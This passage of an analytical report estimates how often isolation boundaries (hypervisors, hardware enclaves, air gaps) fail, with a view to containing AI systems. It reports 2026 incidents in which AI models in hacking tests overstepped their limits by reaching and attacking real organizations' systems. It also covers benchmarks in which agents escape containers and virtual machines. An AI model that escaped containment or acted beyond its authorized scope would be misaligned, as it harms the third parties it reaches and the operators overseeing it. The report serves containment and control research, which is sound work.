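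Commercial hypervisors are starting to use formal verification. In December 2025, Amazon announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small component that keeps virtual machines apart on servers with its Graviton5 processors, and said it had formally verified this isolation. Even a full year without a known breach would only put the rule-of-three limit at three breaches a year, so its record is still too short to tell us much about its breach rate. An operator would learn more from the list of assumptions in Amazon's proof. AI-assisted proofs may make such components much more common.

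### Hardware enclaves

Flaws in processors matter most for enclaves, which rely on the chip to keep out even the host's own kernel. The main designs are Intel's SGX, which protects part of a program, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV, which protect a whole virtual machine. Academic researchers have broken all three. The table lists only well-known attacks, 12 in all, so the true total is higher.

| Attack | Year published | Design | Needed physical access? |
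|---|---|---|---|
| SEVered | 2018 | AMD SEV | No |
| Foreshadow | 2018 | Intel SGX | No |
| Plundervolt | 2019 | Intel SGX | No |
| One Glitch to Rule Them All | 2021 | AMD SEV | Yes |
| ÆPIC Leak | 2022 | Intel SGX | No |
| Downfall | 2023 | Intel SGX | No |
| CacheWarp | 2023 | AMD SEV | No |
| BadRAM | 2024 | AMD SEV | Usually, for a short time |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV | Yes |
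| WireTap | 2025 | Intel SGX | Yes |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV | Yes |
| StackWarp | 2026 | AMD SEV | No |

Seven of the 12 attacks, nearly one a year since 2018, needed only control of software on the machine, which an enclave is supposed to withstand. One of the first seven attacks needed physical access, and four of the last five usually did. Software attacks may have become harder, or researchers may have found that physical attacks had become cheap. The equipment for Battering RAM cost about $50, and the equipment for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000.

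Intel and AMD consider the physical attacks of 2025 to be outside the protection they promise. A count of breaches that used the vendors' definitions would exclude these attacks, just as one that used Microsoft's would exclude some container escapes. Whether these exclusions are reasonable depends on who might attack. A company that rents servers, for example, has to count the physical attacks unless it trusts the data center's staff.

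In a control plan, an enclave could protect something from the AI system, such as a monitor's signing key on a machine that the system might take over, but it would not contain the system itself. Unless a person helps it, an AI system acting only through software could not attach equipment to a memory module, so the seven software attacks are the relevant record. Those attacks came from people who wanted to publish, and an intelligence agency with a similar attack would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

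### Air gaps

The best count of breached air gaps comes from the security firm ESET (2021), which reviewed every publicly known set of malicious tools built to carry data or commands between an isolated network and an attacker. It found 17 in about 15 years, or 1.1 a year, with a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 1.8. ESET counted tools, not victims, and one tool may have reached many networks. Nobody knows how many isolated networks exist, so the share that attackers have breached is unknown.

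All 17 tools used USB drives to cross the air gap. In most cases the attacker first took over a machine with an internet connection and waited for somebody to plug in a drive that would later go into an isolated machine. In rarer cases there was no connected machine, and an operator or collaborator on site apparently carried out the attack. About half of the tools could send stolen data out but could not receive new commands from the attacker.

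Academics have shown many ways to get data across an air gap without a drive or cable, for example through faint radio signals. ESET found no publicly confirmed attack that used one. Attackers had little reason to try these methods while USB drives kept working, so the lack of confirmed attacks does not show that the methods fail in practice. ESET researcher Alexis Dorais-Joncas names outdated systems and poor employee habits as the weaknesses that attackers can still exploit.

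Later cases look similar. In 2023, Kaspersky, another security firm, described tools that used removable drives to take data from isolated systems at industrial companies in Eastern Europe. In 2024, ESET reported that a group it calls GoldenJackal had used USB drives against isolated machines at a South Asian embassy in Belarus and, between 2022 and 2024, at a government organization in Europe.

Secrecy affects this record more than any other. Security companies usually discover attacks because their products report back from customers' machines, and a product on an isolated network cannot do that. SecurityWeek notes that one of the tools dates from 2005 but was not publicly described until 2014. Three of ESET's 17 are known only from leaked documents, without any samples. Four of the 17 were discovered in the first half of 2020, a rate of eight a year compared with fewer than one a year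 before that, though attackers probably did not become nine times as active in those six months.

The cases also differ from AI containment because the attackers started outside and had to get their code onto an isolated machine before they could steal anything. An AI system that runs behind an air gap is already on that machine, and people will regularly carry its results out. The records are therefore more informative about the drives used to move data than about the lack of a network connection, and they suggest that operators should check everything that leaves.

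### Strength, little testing or secrecy

| Boundary | What people have recorded | Known exposure | Main reason for the low count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker's own code | 5 CVE records, no full escape shown | 8.6 years; number of attempts unknown | Partly strength, partly little testing |
| seL4 | A proof, and one known hardware failure outside it | One public six-week trial | Strength, within the proof's assumptions |
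| Enclaves | At least 12 published attacks | Steady academic study since 2018 | The count is not low; secrecy may hide more |
| Air gaps | 17 sets of tools by 2021, and a few since | Number of networks unknown | Secrecy |

We can check the last column by looking at what happened when people searched harder. Vercel advertised prizes for two weeks, and in that time researchers found a way through the kernel beneath Firecracker. The speed of that discovery suggests that a lack of effort explains much of the earlier absence of known breaches, at least for Firecracker and the kernel together. Vercel paid only for flaws that researchers demonstrated live, so the results leave out suspected flaws that nobody could demonstrate. Firecracker's own code had no known escape during the same two weeks, which is modest evidence that it is strong.

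More searching would probably not turn up many flaws in the parts of seL4 that the proofs cover, but it could well turn up more in processors, drivers and unverified configurations. A rate based on similar hardware or ordinary drivers is a better starting point for these than seL4's clean record.

For air gaps, more effort by defenders would mostly reveal breaches that have already happened. The count for 2020 to 2026 will probably keep rising for years, so the known total is best treated as a minimum.

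## What has been recorded when an AI system was behind the boundary

People carried out nearly all the breaches counted so far, though many of them used AI tools. In 2026, developers began publishing cases in which an AI system inside a test environment reached machines that were off limits. These cases are few, but they are closer to the situation an AI control plan has to handle.

The chance that an AI system gets out during one session can be split into three parts:

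P(gets out) = P(a way out exists) × P(the system tries it) × P(the attempt works)

Here the chance of trying means the chance that a system tries to get out if a way out exists, and the chance of success means the chance that it gets out if it tries. The incidents of 2026 are mostly evidence about whether ways out existed and whether models used them. Tests in which researchers tell an agent to escape are evidence about whether an attempt works.

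### The incidents of 2026

The main incidents all happened during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had asked their models to solve capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They ran these tests without some of the safeguards in their public products because they wanted to measure what the models could do.

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The environment had no direct internet connection, but the models were allowed to contact a package server to install software. OpenAI blamed a previously unknown flaw in that server. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested and validated the environment beforehand.

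The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own tests. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30 and added a fourth incident in September. OpenAI and Meta confirmed similar cases in August, and Google in September. All of these took place in tests run with Irregular, a company that measures models' hacking abilities for AI developers. OpenAI (2026) described its case on August 4. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) dates Meta's disclosure to August 5, and The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) includes Meta's statement. Sabin (2026) quotes Google and Irregular in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*.

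| Developer and model | Date | What the model reached | Cause given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | May to July 2026 | Parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's production systems | Previously unknown flaws | OpenAI |
| Anthropic: four Claude models | January 2026, then from April | Three organizations' systems, and other parties' systems in the January case | Misconfiguration | Anthropic |
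| OpenAI: models not named | Irregular told OpenAI on July 29, 2026 | One real website | Misconfiguration | OpenAI |
| Meta: Muse Spark 1.1 | Disclosed August 5, 2026 | One outside service | Misconfiguration by Irregular | The Star |
| Google: Gemini | May 2026 | Three companies' systems | Internet access left on by mistake, according to Irregular | Sabin |

Only OpenAI's Hugging Face case involved a boundary that was in place and failed. The models got out through the package server, not the virtual machine, so the case counts as a breached network filter rather than a hypervisor escape. The filter failed more than once. OpenAI dates the first unintended internet access to May 26. The company had rebuilt the server by July 8, but the models regained access that day.

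The cause a developer gives for an incident explains why a way out existed, but not why the model used it. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had apparently mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had changed its assessment. It found that the models had sometimes acted recklessly and tended to disregard evidence that the internet was real. It still thought none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

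In another case, the test deliberately had no boundary. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave agents open internet access. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, and the institute identified 19 events. OpenAI says two of them involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in the same test. The agents' instructions named the networks they could attack, so the models broke a limit they had been told to follow rather than one enforced from outside.

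Two smaller cases are less well documented. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which an OpenAI model escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, and OpenAI paused the model. In October, the AI Incident Database listed tests by Trajectory Labs in which agents given an impossible task probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organization. In a later test, agents got around a redirect and reached the site again. Epoch AI reported that the agents accessed no private information.

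### One incident in 47,000 sessions

Anthropic's first disclosure is the only one with an exact denominator. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents:

3 / 141,006 = 1 in 47,000

The 95% Poisson limits for three events are 0.62 and 8.77. Dividing each by 141,006 gives an interval from about 1 in 230,000 to 1 in 16,000.

This rate is based on the number of incidents. One of the three incidents consisted of four sessions that all attacked the same company, so six sessions reached real systems. The rate per session is 6 / 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. An analyst has to choose which rate to report, just as when several flaws make up one breach.

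The fourth incident does not simply raise the count from three to four. Anthropic found it in August, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed, so it was not among the 141,006 sessions. If the missed set contained n sessions, the new rate is

4 / (141,006 + n)

Anthropic did not give n in its September assessment. If n is very small, the rate is about 1 in 35,000. If n is about 47,000, the rate is unchanged, and if n is larger, the rate falls. These figures are all well inside the original interval, so the fourth incident changes the estimate less than it lowers confidence in the first search, which missed one of the four incidents now known.

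Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and many tests unrelated to hacking. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. That is a rate of 1 in 120 million, about 2,600 times lower than the earlier 1 in 47,000. The rate fell because the wider search added a huge number of sessions in which the model probably lacked an open connection, an instruction to attack anything, or both, not because the models or the boundaries had changed.

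The count also depends on how serious an event must be to qualify. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases from October's review, such as Claude running commands on a server through a basic flaw, or getting around a restriction to reach data. Anthropic says these had minimal real-world impact, but including them would raise the count.

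### Why the session is the wrong unit

The interval above assumes that sessions are independent, but many of them ran in the same environment. If somebody left that environment's internet connection open, it was open for every session there.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that 2% of test environments have an open connection by mistake, and that in those environments a model attacks a real system in one session out of 1,000. The overall rate is 1 in 50,000, close to Anthropic's. A developer now plans 10,000 sessions:

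| Arrangement | Expected incidents | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Each session has its own environment | 0.2 | 18% |
| All sessions share one environment | 0.2 | 2% |

If the sessions share an environment, the developer will probably see no incidents, but should expect about ten if that environment is one of the faulty 2%. A rate per session doesn't show this difference, or that the most useful precaution is to check the connection before the first session starts.

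It would be better to measure the failure rate per separately configured environment than per session. The 141,006 sessions could have come from 30 environments or from 3,000. If three environments were faulty, the failure rate would be 10% with 30 environments and 0.1% with 3,000. An operator setting up a new environment needs to know this rate, but Anthropic's July disclosure does not give the number of environments.

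The same problem affects any comparison between developers. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces all the later disclosures to the issue that a customer made public on July 30, and says it came from a single test scenario, but Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. Even if Anthropic is right, the nine incidents (four from Anthropic, three from Google, and one each from OpenAI and Meta) are not independent failures, because one company set up all the tests. There may also be fewer victims than it seems. Irregular reports that models from several developers attacked the same real website, whose name happened to match a fictional company's in the test.

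Irregular says these incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, which is consistent with Anthropic's rate but has the same weakness. Irregular also notes that the incidents usually came late in a session, often after hundreds of steps, so a short session may carry much less risk than a long one. Anthropic reports that its seven sessions each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Incidents per hour of work would be a better measure than incidents per session of how often a model uses an opening, though not of how often people leave one.

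Anthropic's models used an open connection, so there was no boundary for them to breach. Anthropic itself contrasts its models with OpenAI's, which exploited a new flaw. Not everyone involved was clear on whether there was supposed to be a boundary. Sabin cites a person familiar with the matter who said that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, which left it unclear how to run tests that normally had internet access.

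Anthropic's incidents therefore count as misconfigurations. The July review includes no case of a model defeating a working barrier in 141,006 sessions. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the rate is 3 / 141,006, or 1 in 47,000, which is coincidentally the same figure as before. This limit is weak evidence that network filters can hold a capable model, because most of the sessions, like most of Firecracker's trillions of runs, probably included no attempt to get out.

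### Tests in which agents were told to escape

Researchers can test whether an escape attempt would work by planting a way out and asking an agent to find it. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) did this for containers in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, using 18 tasks that each contain a known flaw or misconfiguration. The researchers tell the agent that it is in a container and that its goal is to escape, but not which weakness they planted. The agent succeeds if it reads a particular file on the host. The host is itself a virtual machine, so a successful escape does no harm.

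Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, succeeded in 56% of its attempts at the tasks. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded at least once on every task.

These two results use different measures, which makes the improvement look larger than it was. The researchers gave each model five samples per task. A model with a 56% chance of success on every task would solve any given task at least once with probability

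1 − (1 − 0.56)^5 = 98%

so it could come close to a perfect score on the second measure without any improvement. Comparing samples with samples is fairer. Mythos Preview failed 14 times. If it ran the full 90 samples, it succeeded in about 84% of them, compared with 56% for Opus 4.5. (Marchand and colleagues also give a figure of 49% for Opus 4.5.)

Performance on the hardest tasks still improved greatly. In the first round of tests, no model solved any task in the top two of five difficulty levels. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* estimates that the hardest would take an experienced security professional one to two hours. Mythos Preview solved all of them at least once. In all 14 of its failures, the sandbox had stopped responding after the agent's actions, so crashes may have limited its score more than a lack of skill did. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure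 because in real use it would attract attention and end the agent's access.

The later model could also use up to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per sample, 40 times the 2.5 million that Opus 4.5 had. In the first round, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so some of the improvement probably came from the additional tokens. Many samples in that round cost only about $1, so cost is unlikely to limit how often an agent can try.

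The biggest limitation is that every task contained a way out, so the results apply to containers that somebody has misconfigured or failed to patch. They do not show how often an agent could escape from a well-maintained one. The results can be combined with an estimate of how often a weakness is present. Suppose a container host has a known, unpatched escape flaw for 21% of the year, like the hypervisor in the earlier patching example. If an agent could use 84% of such flaws, an attempt at a random moment would have about an 18% chance of success (0.21 × 0.84). An agent that could wait for the next flaw to become public would have a better chance.

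While developing the benchmark, the researchers also discovered four unintended escape paths, which models had used. The researchers were security specialists building an environment specifically to study escapes, so ordinary developers seem likely to leave at least as many.

There is much less evidence about hypervisors, which the benchmark did not cover. In August 2026, a tester at the security firm Trail of Bits asked an agent to escape from an ordinary virtual machine, and it escaped three times. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the tester's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough to contain an agent with strong hacking skills. The trial shows that such an escape is possible, but it involved only one tester and one machine, which is too few to estimate a rate for hypervisors in general.

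Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports a similar result from an internal test at Anthropic. Researchers told Mythos Preview to try to escape a restricted environment, and the model reached the internet and sent a message to one of them.

### Ability when asked and behavior in ordinary use

An agent that can escape when asked to may never try during ordinary work. A model that scores low on an escape test may also still be able to escape. Marchand and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of samples, while the older GPT-5 succeeded in 50%. They suggest that training may have weakened some of GPT-5.2's skills. But GPT-5.2 stopped before its budget ran out in 92% of its failures, and it often brought up authorization, so some of the difference may come from unwillingness.

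The incidents have the opposite bias. The models had been told to attack something and lacked the usual safeguards, so they probably tried to reach forbidden systems more often than they would in ordinary use. Anthropic considers the behavior unlikely when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. OpenAI tested how often a model compromises infrastructure during the same kind of exercise, and found that the rate can fall by more than a factor of 100 when the model runs with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software.

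A reduction of that size is valuable but may not be enough at scale. If a model tried to get out in 1 in 100 sessions during a test, and in 1 in 10,000 with the production setup, a company running a million such sessions would still see 100 attempts a day if it ran them daily. The rate should be lower in ordinary sessions than in hacking exercises, but nobody has published a rate for ordinary sessions.

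The task also matters, because models seem more likely to look for a way past a boundary when they cannot finish a task by permitted means. Before the Hugging Face incident, 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other through unauthorized messages, so each was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700. In two of Anthropic's first three incidents, Claude likewise turned to real systems after it had trouble reaching its intended target. Ordinary users also give agents impossible tasks, for example by asking for a change that the agent has no permission to make. The breach rate in sessions like these would be more informative than the rate across all sessions.

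Some models stopped on their own. According to Sabin, Gemini did so once it recognized that it had reached real companies, and so did the internal research model in one of Anthropic's incidents. But when Anthropic reran that session from various points, the model continued its attack in most reruns. Anthropic thinks the original outcome may have been lucky. A single session in which a model stops is therefore weak evidence that it would stop again.

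Repeated trials are more informative. Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents in a simulation, including an exercise that a model could solve only by going outside its permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of trials, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In the simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do if they thought it was real.

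The figure an operator should use depends on what the boundary is for. To estimate how often an agent will cause an accident during routine coding, the operator needs the rate of attempts in that setting, and a rate based on the incidents is probably too high. For AI control, which assumes that the model may be trying to cause harm, the operator should set the chance of an attempt to 1 and rely on tests of what agents can do when asked to escape.

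## Correcting the rates for effort, time and missing records

A breach rate computed from past records depends on how hard people searched, what they published and what the software was like at the time. Applying that rate to an AI system next year requires correcting for all three, and some corrections raise the rate while others lower it.

### Uneven searching and unpublished failures

Researchers spend more time on popular products because finding a flaw in one earns them more money and attention. A rate per year therefore makes a popular boundary look weaker than an obscure one of the same quality. Suppose researchers find six escapes from a popular hypervisor in one year after 120 person-months of expert work, and one escape from an obscure hypervisor after 10 person-months. The popular product has six times as many escapes per year, but the obscure one has twice as many per person-month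 (0.1 against 0.05). An AI system inside the obscure product has no other target, so the rate per person-month is the better guide.

New software also tends to look more secure than it is. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) studied the period from a version's release to its fourth reported flaw. They found a "honeymoon" before the first flaw was reported, which they attributed largely to attackers still learning the software. A first year without reported flaws therefore makes the estimated rate too low.

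Unpublished failures make the measured success rate per attempt too high. The invented hypervisor from earlier had three breaches in 12 staged attempts, or 25%. If other teams made 28 more attempts that all failed and went unpublished, the true rate is 3 out of 40, or 7.5%. The rate per month of work is also too high, because it leaves out the months spent on those failures. The rate per calendar year is unaffected, because failed attempts don't change the number of breaches or years.

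### Breaches that stay secret

Undisclosed breaches make every kind of rate too low. The best-known evidence on how long flaws stay secret is now historical. It comes from a 2017 study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, they obtained data on 207 exploits that a private research group had developed between 2002 and 2016. Members of the group were active in the legal and semi-legal markets for exploits.

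Ablon reported in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* that the exploits and the flaws behind them had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years after discovery. About a quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. About 40% of the flaws were still not public at the time of the study, according to Threatpost. Two parties seldom found the same flaw. Outsiders had found about 5.7% of a given stockpile after a year, according to RAND's summary, which Forno (2017) reposted in *The Life and Times of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Their Exploits*.

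With lifetimes this long, even a low rate of discovery can mean that somebody nearly always has a way in. Suppose private groups find 0.3 escapes a year from a hypervisor, and each escape stays private for 6.9 years. The average number of private escapes in existence is then

0.3 × 6.9 = 2.07

If the discoveries are independent, the chance that at least one exists at a given moment is 1 − e^(−2.07), or 87%. The public record might show nothing during those years.

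RAND's numbers come from one group, which may have preferred flaws that it expected to last. Researchers at Harvard found more overlap between searchers, estimating that 15–20% of flaws were independently rediscovered within a year. They used public bug records for software such as browsers, which many people search at once, so a higher figure is unsurprising. Herr, Ablon and colleagues discussed both studies on a conference panel in 2017.

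The overlap appears to be larger now. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's automated system found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel in 2026, people were already publicly discussing a third of them. This is not a yearly rate, so it can't replace RAND's 5.7%. But it fits with Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List*, which describes complaints from Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, about duplicate AI reports on the kernel's security list. People who use similar tools tend to find the same flaws. Secret flaws will probably not last as long as they did in RAND's data, provided that someone who finds them also gets them fixed.

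### The dispute over depletion

Software changes while an analyst collects the record. Developers fix old flaws, which makes a past rate too high for the current version, but they also add code with new flaws, which makes the rate too low. Which effect is larger depends partly on whether fixing flaws noticeably reduces the number left to find.

Rescorla (2005), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, doubted that the rate at which people find flaws in a given piece of software falls over time. The available data could not rule out a constant rate over long periods. If the rate is constant, removing one flaw barely lowers the chance that an attacker finds another, while publishing it exposes everyone who has not yet patched. An analyst who agrees with Rescorla can apply a past rate to later years without adjusting it.

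In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) tested the idea on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual emphasis on security. The study covered 15 versions over 7.5 years and found strong statistical evidence that OpenBSD's oldest flaws were being reported less often over time. The decline was slow, and those flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years.

An old system doesn't become flawless, because new code brings new flaws. In the same data, about 61% of the code in the latest version dated from before the study and had not changed since, and 62% of the reported flaws had been there from the start. Old and new code therefore contributed flaws roughly in proportion to their size. In the code that each version added or changed, Ozment and Schechter counted up to 0.033 reported flaws per thousand lines, and they expected that figure to grow as people found more.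 At that density, the roughly three million lines that Linux gained between early 2025 and July 2026 would contain about 100 reported flaws.

Later studies left the question open. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. Both became more secure, but today's developers do not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors did. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found no sign of diminishing returns in 292 flaw reports for Mozilla, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for Tomcat, another server program. For Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them.

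None of these studies, on either side of the dispute, measured the hours spent searching, so a decline in reports can mean that fewer flaws remain or that fewer people are looking.

A more direct test came in 2026 from pancake, who maintains radare2, an open-source program-analysis tool with more than a million lines of code. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes how pancake used early access to OpenAI's flaw-finding program, Daybreak, and fixed everything it found. Anthropic's scanner then reported 372 more flaws, and pancake saw no false positives among them. Fixing everything that one tool could find had still left many flaws in the program.

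Results for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were quite different. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 34 that the project had published. The project had decided that 19 of these were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and was still assessing nine. People had searched curl heavily for years, so there may be few serious flaws left that current tools can find. Searchers of a given ability do seem to run out of flaws to find, but a stronger searcher can find new ones. A breach rate therefore needs a note of who was searching and with what tools.

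### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Finding a flaw does not reduce the number that remain until somebody fixes it and users install the fix. During 2026, fixes fell far behind discoveries. The clearest public data come from Anthropic's ledger for Project Glasswing.

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports VulnCheck's breakdown of the 7,349 entries in the ledger on November 2:

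| Status | Entries |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Of the 5,083 reported flaws, 217 (4.3%) were marked fixed. But Anthropic (2026) also says on its dashboard that maintainers had patched 629 of 5,087 reported flaws (12.4%). KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 are a subset of the 629. It also notes that VulnCheck sells data about flaws, which may account for the sharp tone of VulnCheck's review.

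The trend also depends on which count is used. VulnCheck found only 15 more fixes in the ledger in its November review than in its September review. Over the same period, the dashboard's count of patched flaws rose by 208, from the 421 that Garrity (2026) recorded in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Even by the dashboard's higher count, Anthropic sent about 13 new reports for every new patch. Part of the backlog is recent, since more than half the reports went out between the two reviews and maintainers need time to patch the flaws.

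Garrity counts 18 findings that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them, which suggests that other people were finding some of the same flaws. The jump in duplicates from two to more than 1,600 is not evidence of this, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. VulnCheck reads the jump as a sign that others were finding the flaws while Anthropic held them unreported.

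Many of the unfixed reports would be no use for a breach. In Garrity's September review, among findings where the ratings could be compared, Claude had rated 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. Sultan (2026), in *Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01*, reviewed 481 kernel records from July and judged that none generally needed an emergency patch. A few were urgent for particular setups, including one that let a guest take over its host on machines using AMD's SEV-SNP protection.

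Checking candidate flaws is the slow step. *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by October. Smaller projects that check every finding before reporting it do better. KIberblick's own scanning effort had reported 120 findings to 15 projects, which had fixed 80% of them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a GitHub and Microsoft pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

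The backlog matters for breach rates because it leaves more flaws both findable and unfixed than in earlier years. An AI system doesn't need to see a private report to benefit, because a similar model may find the same flaw by itself.

### When the searcher is an AI system

The historical rates come mostly from people, who are expensive, few and liable to give up. An AI searcher differs most obviously in cost. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's run cost an average of about $1,280 per kernel flaw, and that the agents also built a working exploit for each one. The two researchers in the earlier contest example needed $240,000 for an even chance of a hypervisor escape. The same money would pay for about 188 kernel exploits at OpenAI's average. Hypervisor escapes are much harder, so the real saving is probably smaller.

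AI searchers can also work in parallel. *Η AI εντόπισε 948 ευπάθειες στο Linux μέσα σε μόλις 30 ώρες* (Amprazis, 2026) reports that the whole run took 30 hours, or about one flaw every two minutes. In RAND's data, the median time to turn a flaw into a working exploit was 22 days. At that speed, one person would need 57 years to write 948 exploits, not counting the time to find the flaws.

Persistence raises the chance of success even if each attempt is very likely to fail. If an attempt works one time in 1,000, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts works is

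1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 = 63%

Copies of one model share the same blind spots, so 1,000 attempts by copies count as fewer independent attempts than 1,000 attempts by different people.

An AI system can also use newly published fixes to find flaws in the many machines that don't have them yet. Sometimes developers add a fix to a project's main code but not to the versions people use. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses Nisimi's research into these gaps, which used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find. A model without internet access will have only the fixes in its training data and any its operator lets in.

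These advantages belong mainly to a searcher with a large budget. An agent confined to a small virtual machine can't run a million-dollar search unless it gets computing time elsewhere. It could still benefit from a search run outside, if somebody gives it the results or it can read about a published escape.

### Defenders with the same tools

The opposing argument is that defenders can also search for flaws, and can start earlier. They have the source code, choose what to deploy, and can fix a boundary before any agent runs behind it. On this view, AI might raise the number of recorded flaws for a year or two and then leave software much harder to breach.

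Defenders appear to be speeding up. Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual. According to pancake, Firefox 150 shipped 271 fixes for flaws that Claude Mythos had found. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic used these methods on its own systems, where it does not have to wait for outside maintainers. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical, which makes Ubuntu Linux, moved to a two-week update cycle.

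Writing a correct patch may be harder than finding the flaw. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complex flaws under varied conditions. Few of the patches fixed the flaw completely. Many blocked only some of the ways to reach it or changed how the program behaved. Newer models may do better, and six difficult flaws are not a typical sample, but the result suggests that skilled people will remain a bottleneck for some time.

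The defenders' argument is strongest for an operator who controls the whole boundary and can delay deployment. That operator can search the exact configuration for flaws with the best available model and install the fixes before admitting the agent. The argument is weaker for someone who relies on a product that others maintain, or whose agent is more capable than the model that did the search. The radare2 case suggests that a stronger model can find hundreds of flaws where a weaker one found none.

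### An illustration: ten times the effort

The following example is an illustration, not a forecast. It starts with the invented hypervisor's rate of 0.3 breaches a year and assumes that searching effort rises tenfold, that discoveries rise in proportion, and that nothing else changes. The rate becomes 3 a year. The chance of at least one breach within a month is then

at the old rate: 1 − e^(−0.3 / 12) = 2.5%

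at the new rate: 1 − e^(−3 / 12) = 22%

A tenfold increase in effort is plausible. The hypervisor's record included 60 months of expert work over ten years, or six months of work a year. Ten times that is 60 months a year, which five full-time experts could provide. Two agents working around the clock at an expert's hourly output would exceed it.

The starting rate was also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.06 to 0.88 a year. Multiplying both ends by ten gives a monthly chance of 5% to 52%.

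Defenders could cancel the increase only by searching very thoroughly. If they find and fix a share c of all the flaws that the tenfold effort would uncover, and do so before anyone can use them, the new rate is 3 × (1 − c) a year. To return to 0.3 a year, they would have to fix 90% of those flaws in time. If they fixed a third, the rate would be 2 a year and the monthly chance 15%.

The assumption that discoveries rise in proportion to effort would probably break first, because repeated searches find the same flaws. OpenAI's agents reproduced 1,724 findings, which came down to 948 distinct flaws, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026). Suppose that duplicates explain the whole difference and that every flaw within the agents' reach was equally easy to find. With N such flaws, m findings should produce about

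N × (1 − e^(−m / N))

distinct flaws. Setting m to 1,724 and the result to 948 gives an N of about 1,280. Ten times as many findings would then add only 35% to the number of distinct flaws. In reality some flaws are harder to find than others, so more would remain and the increase would be larger, but it would still probably fall well short of tenfold.

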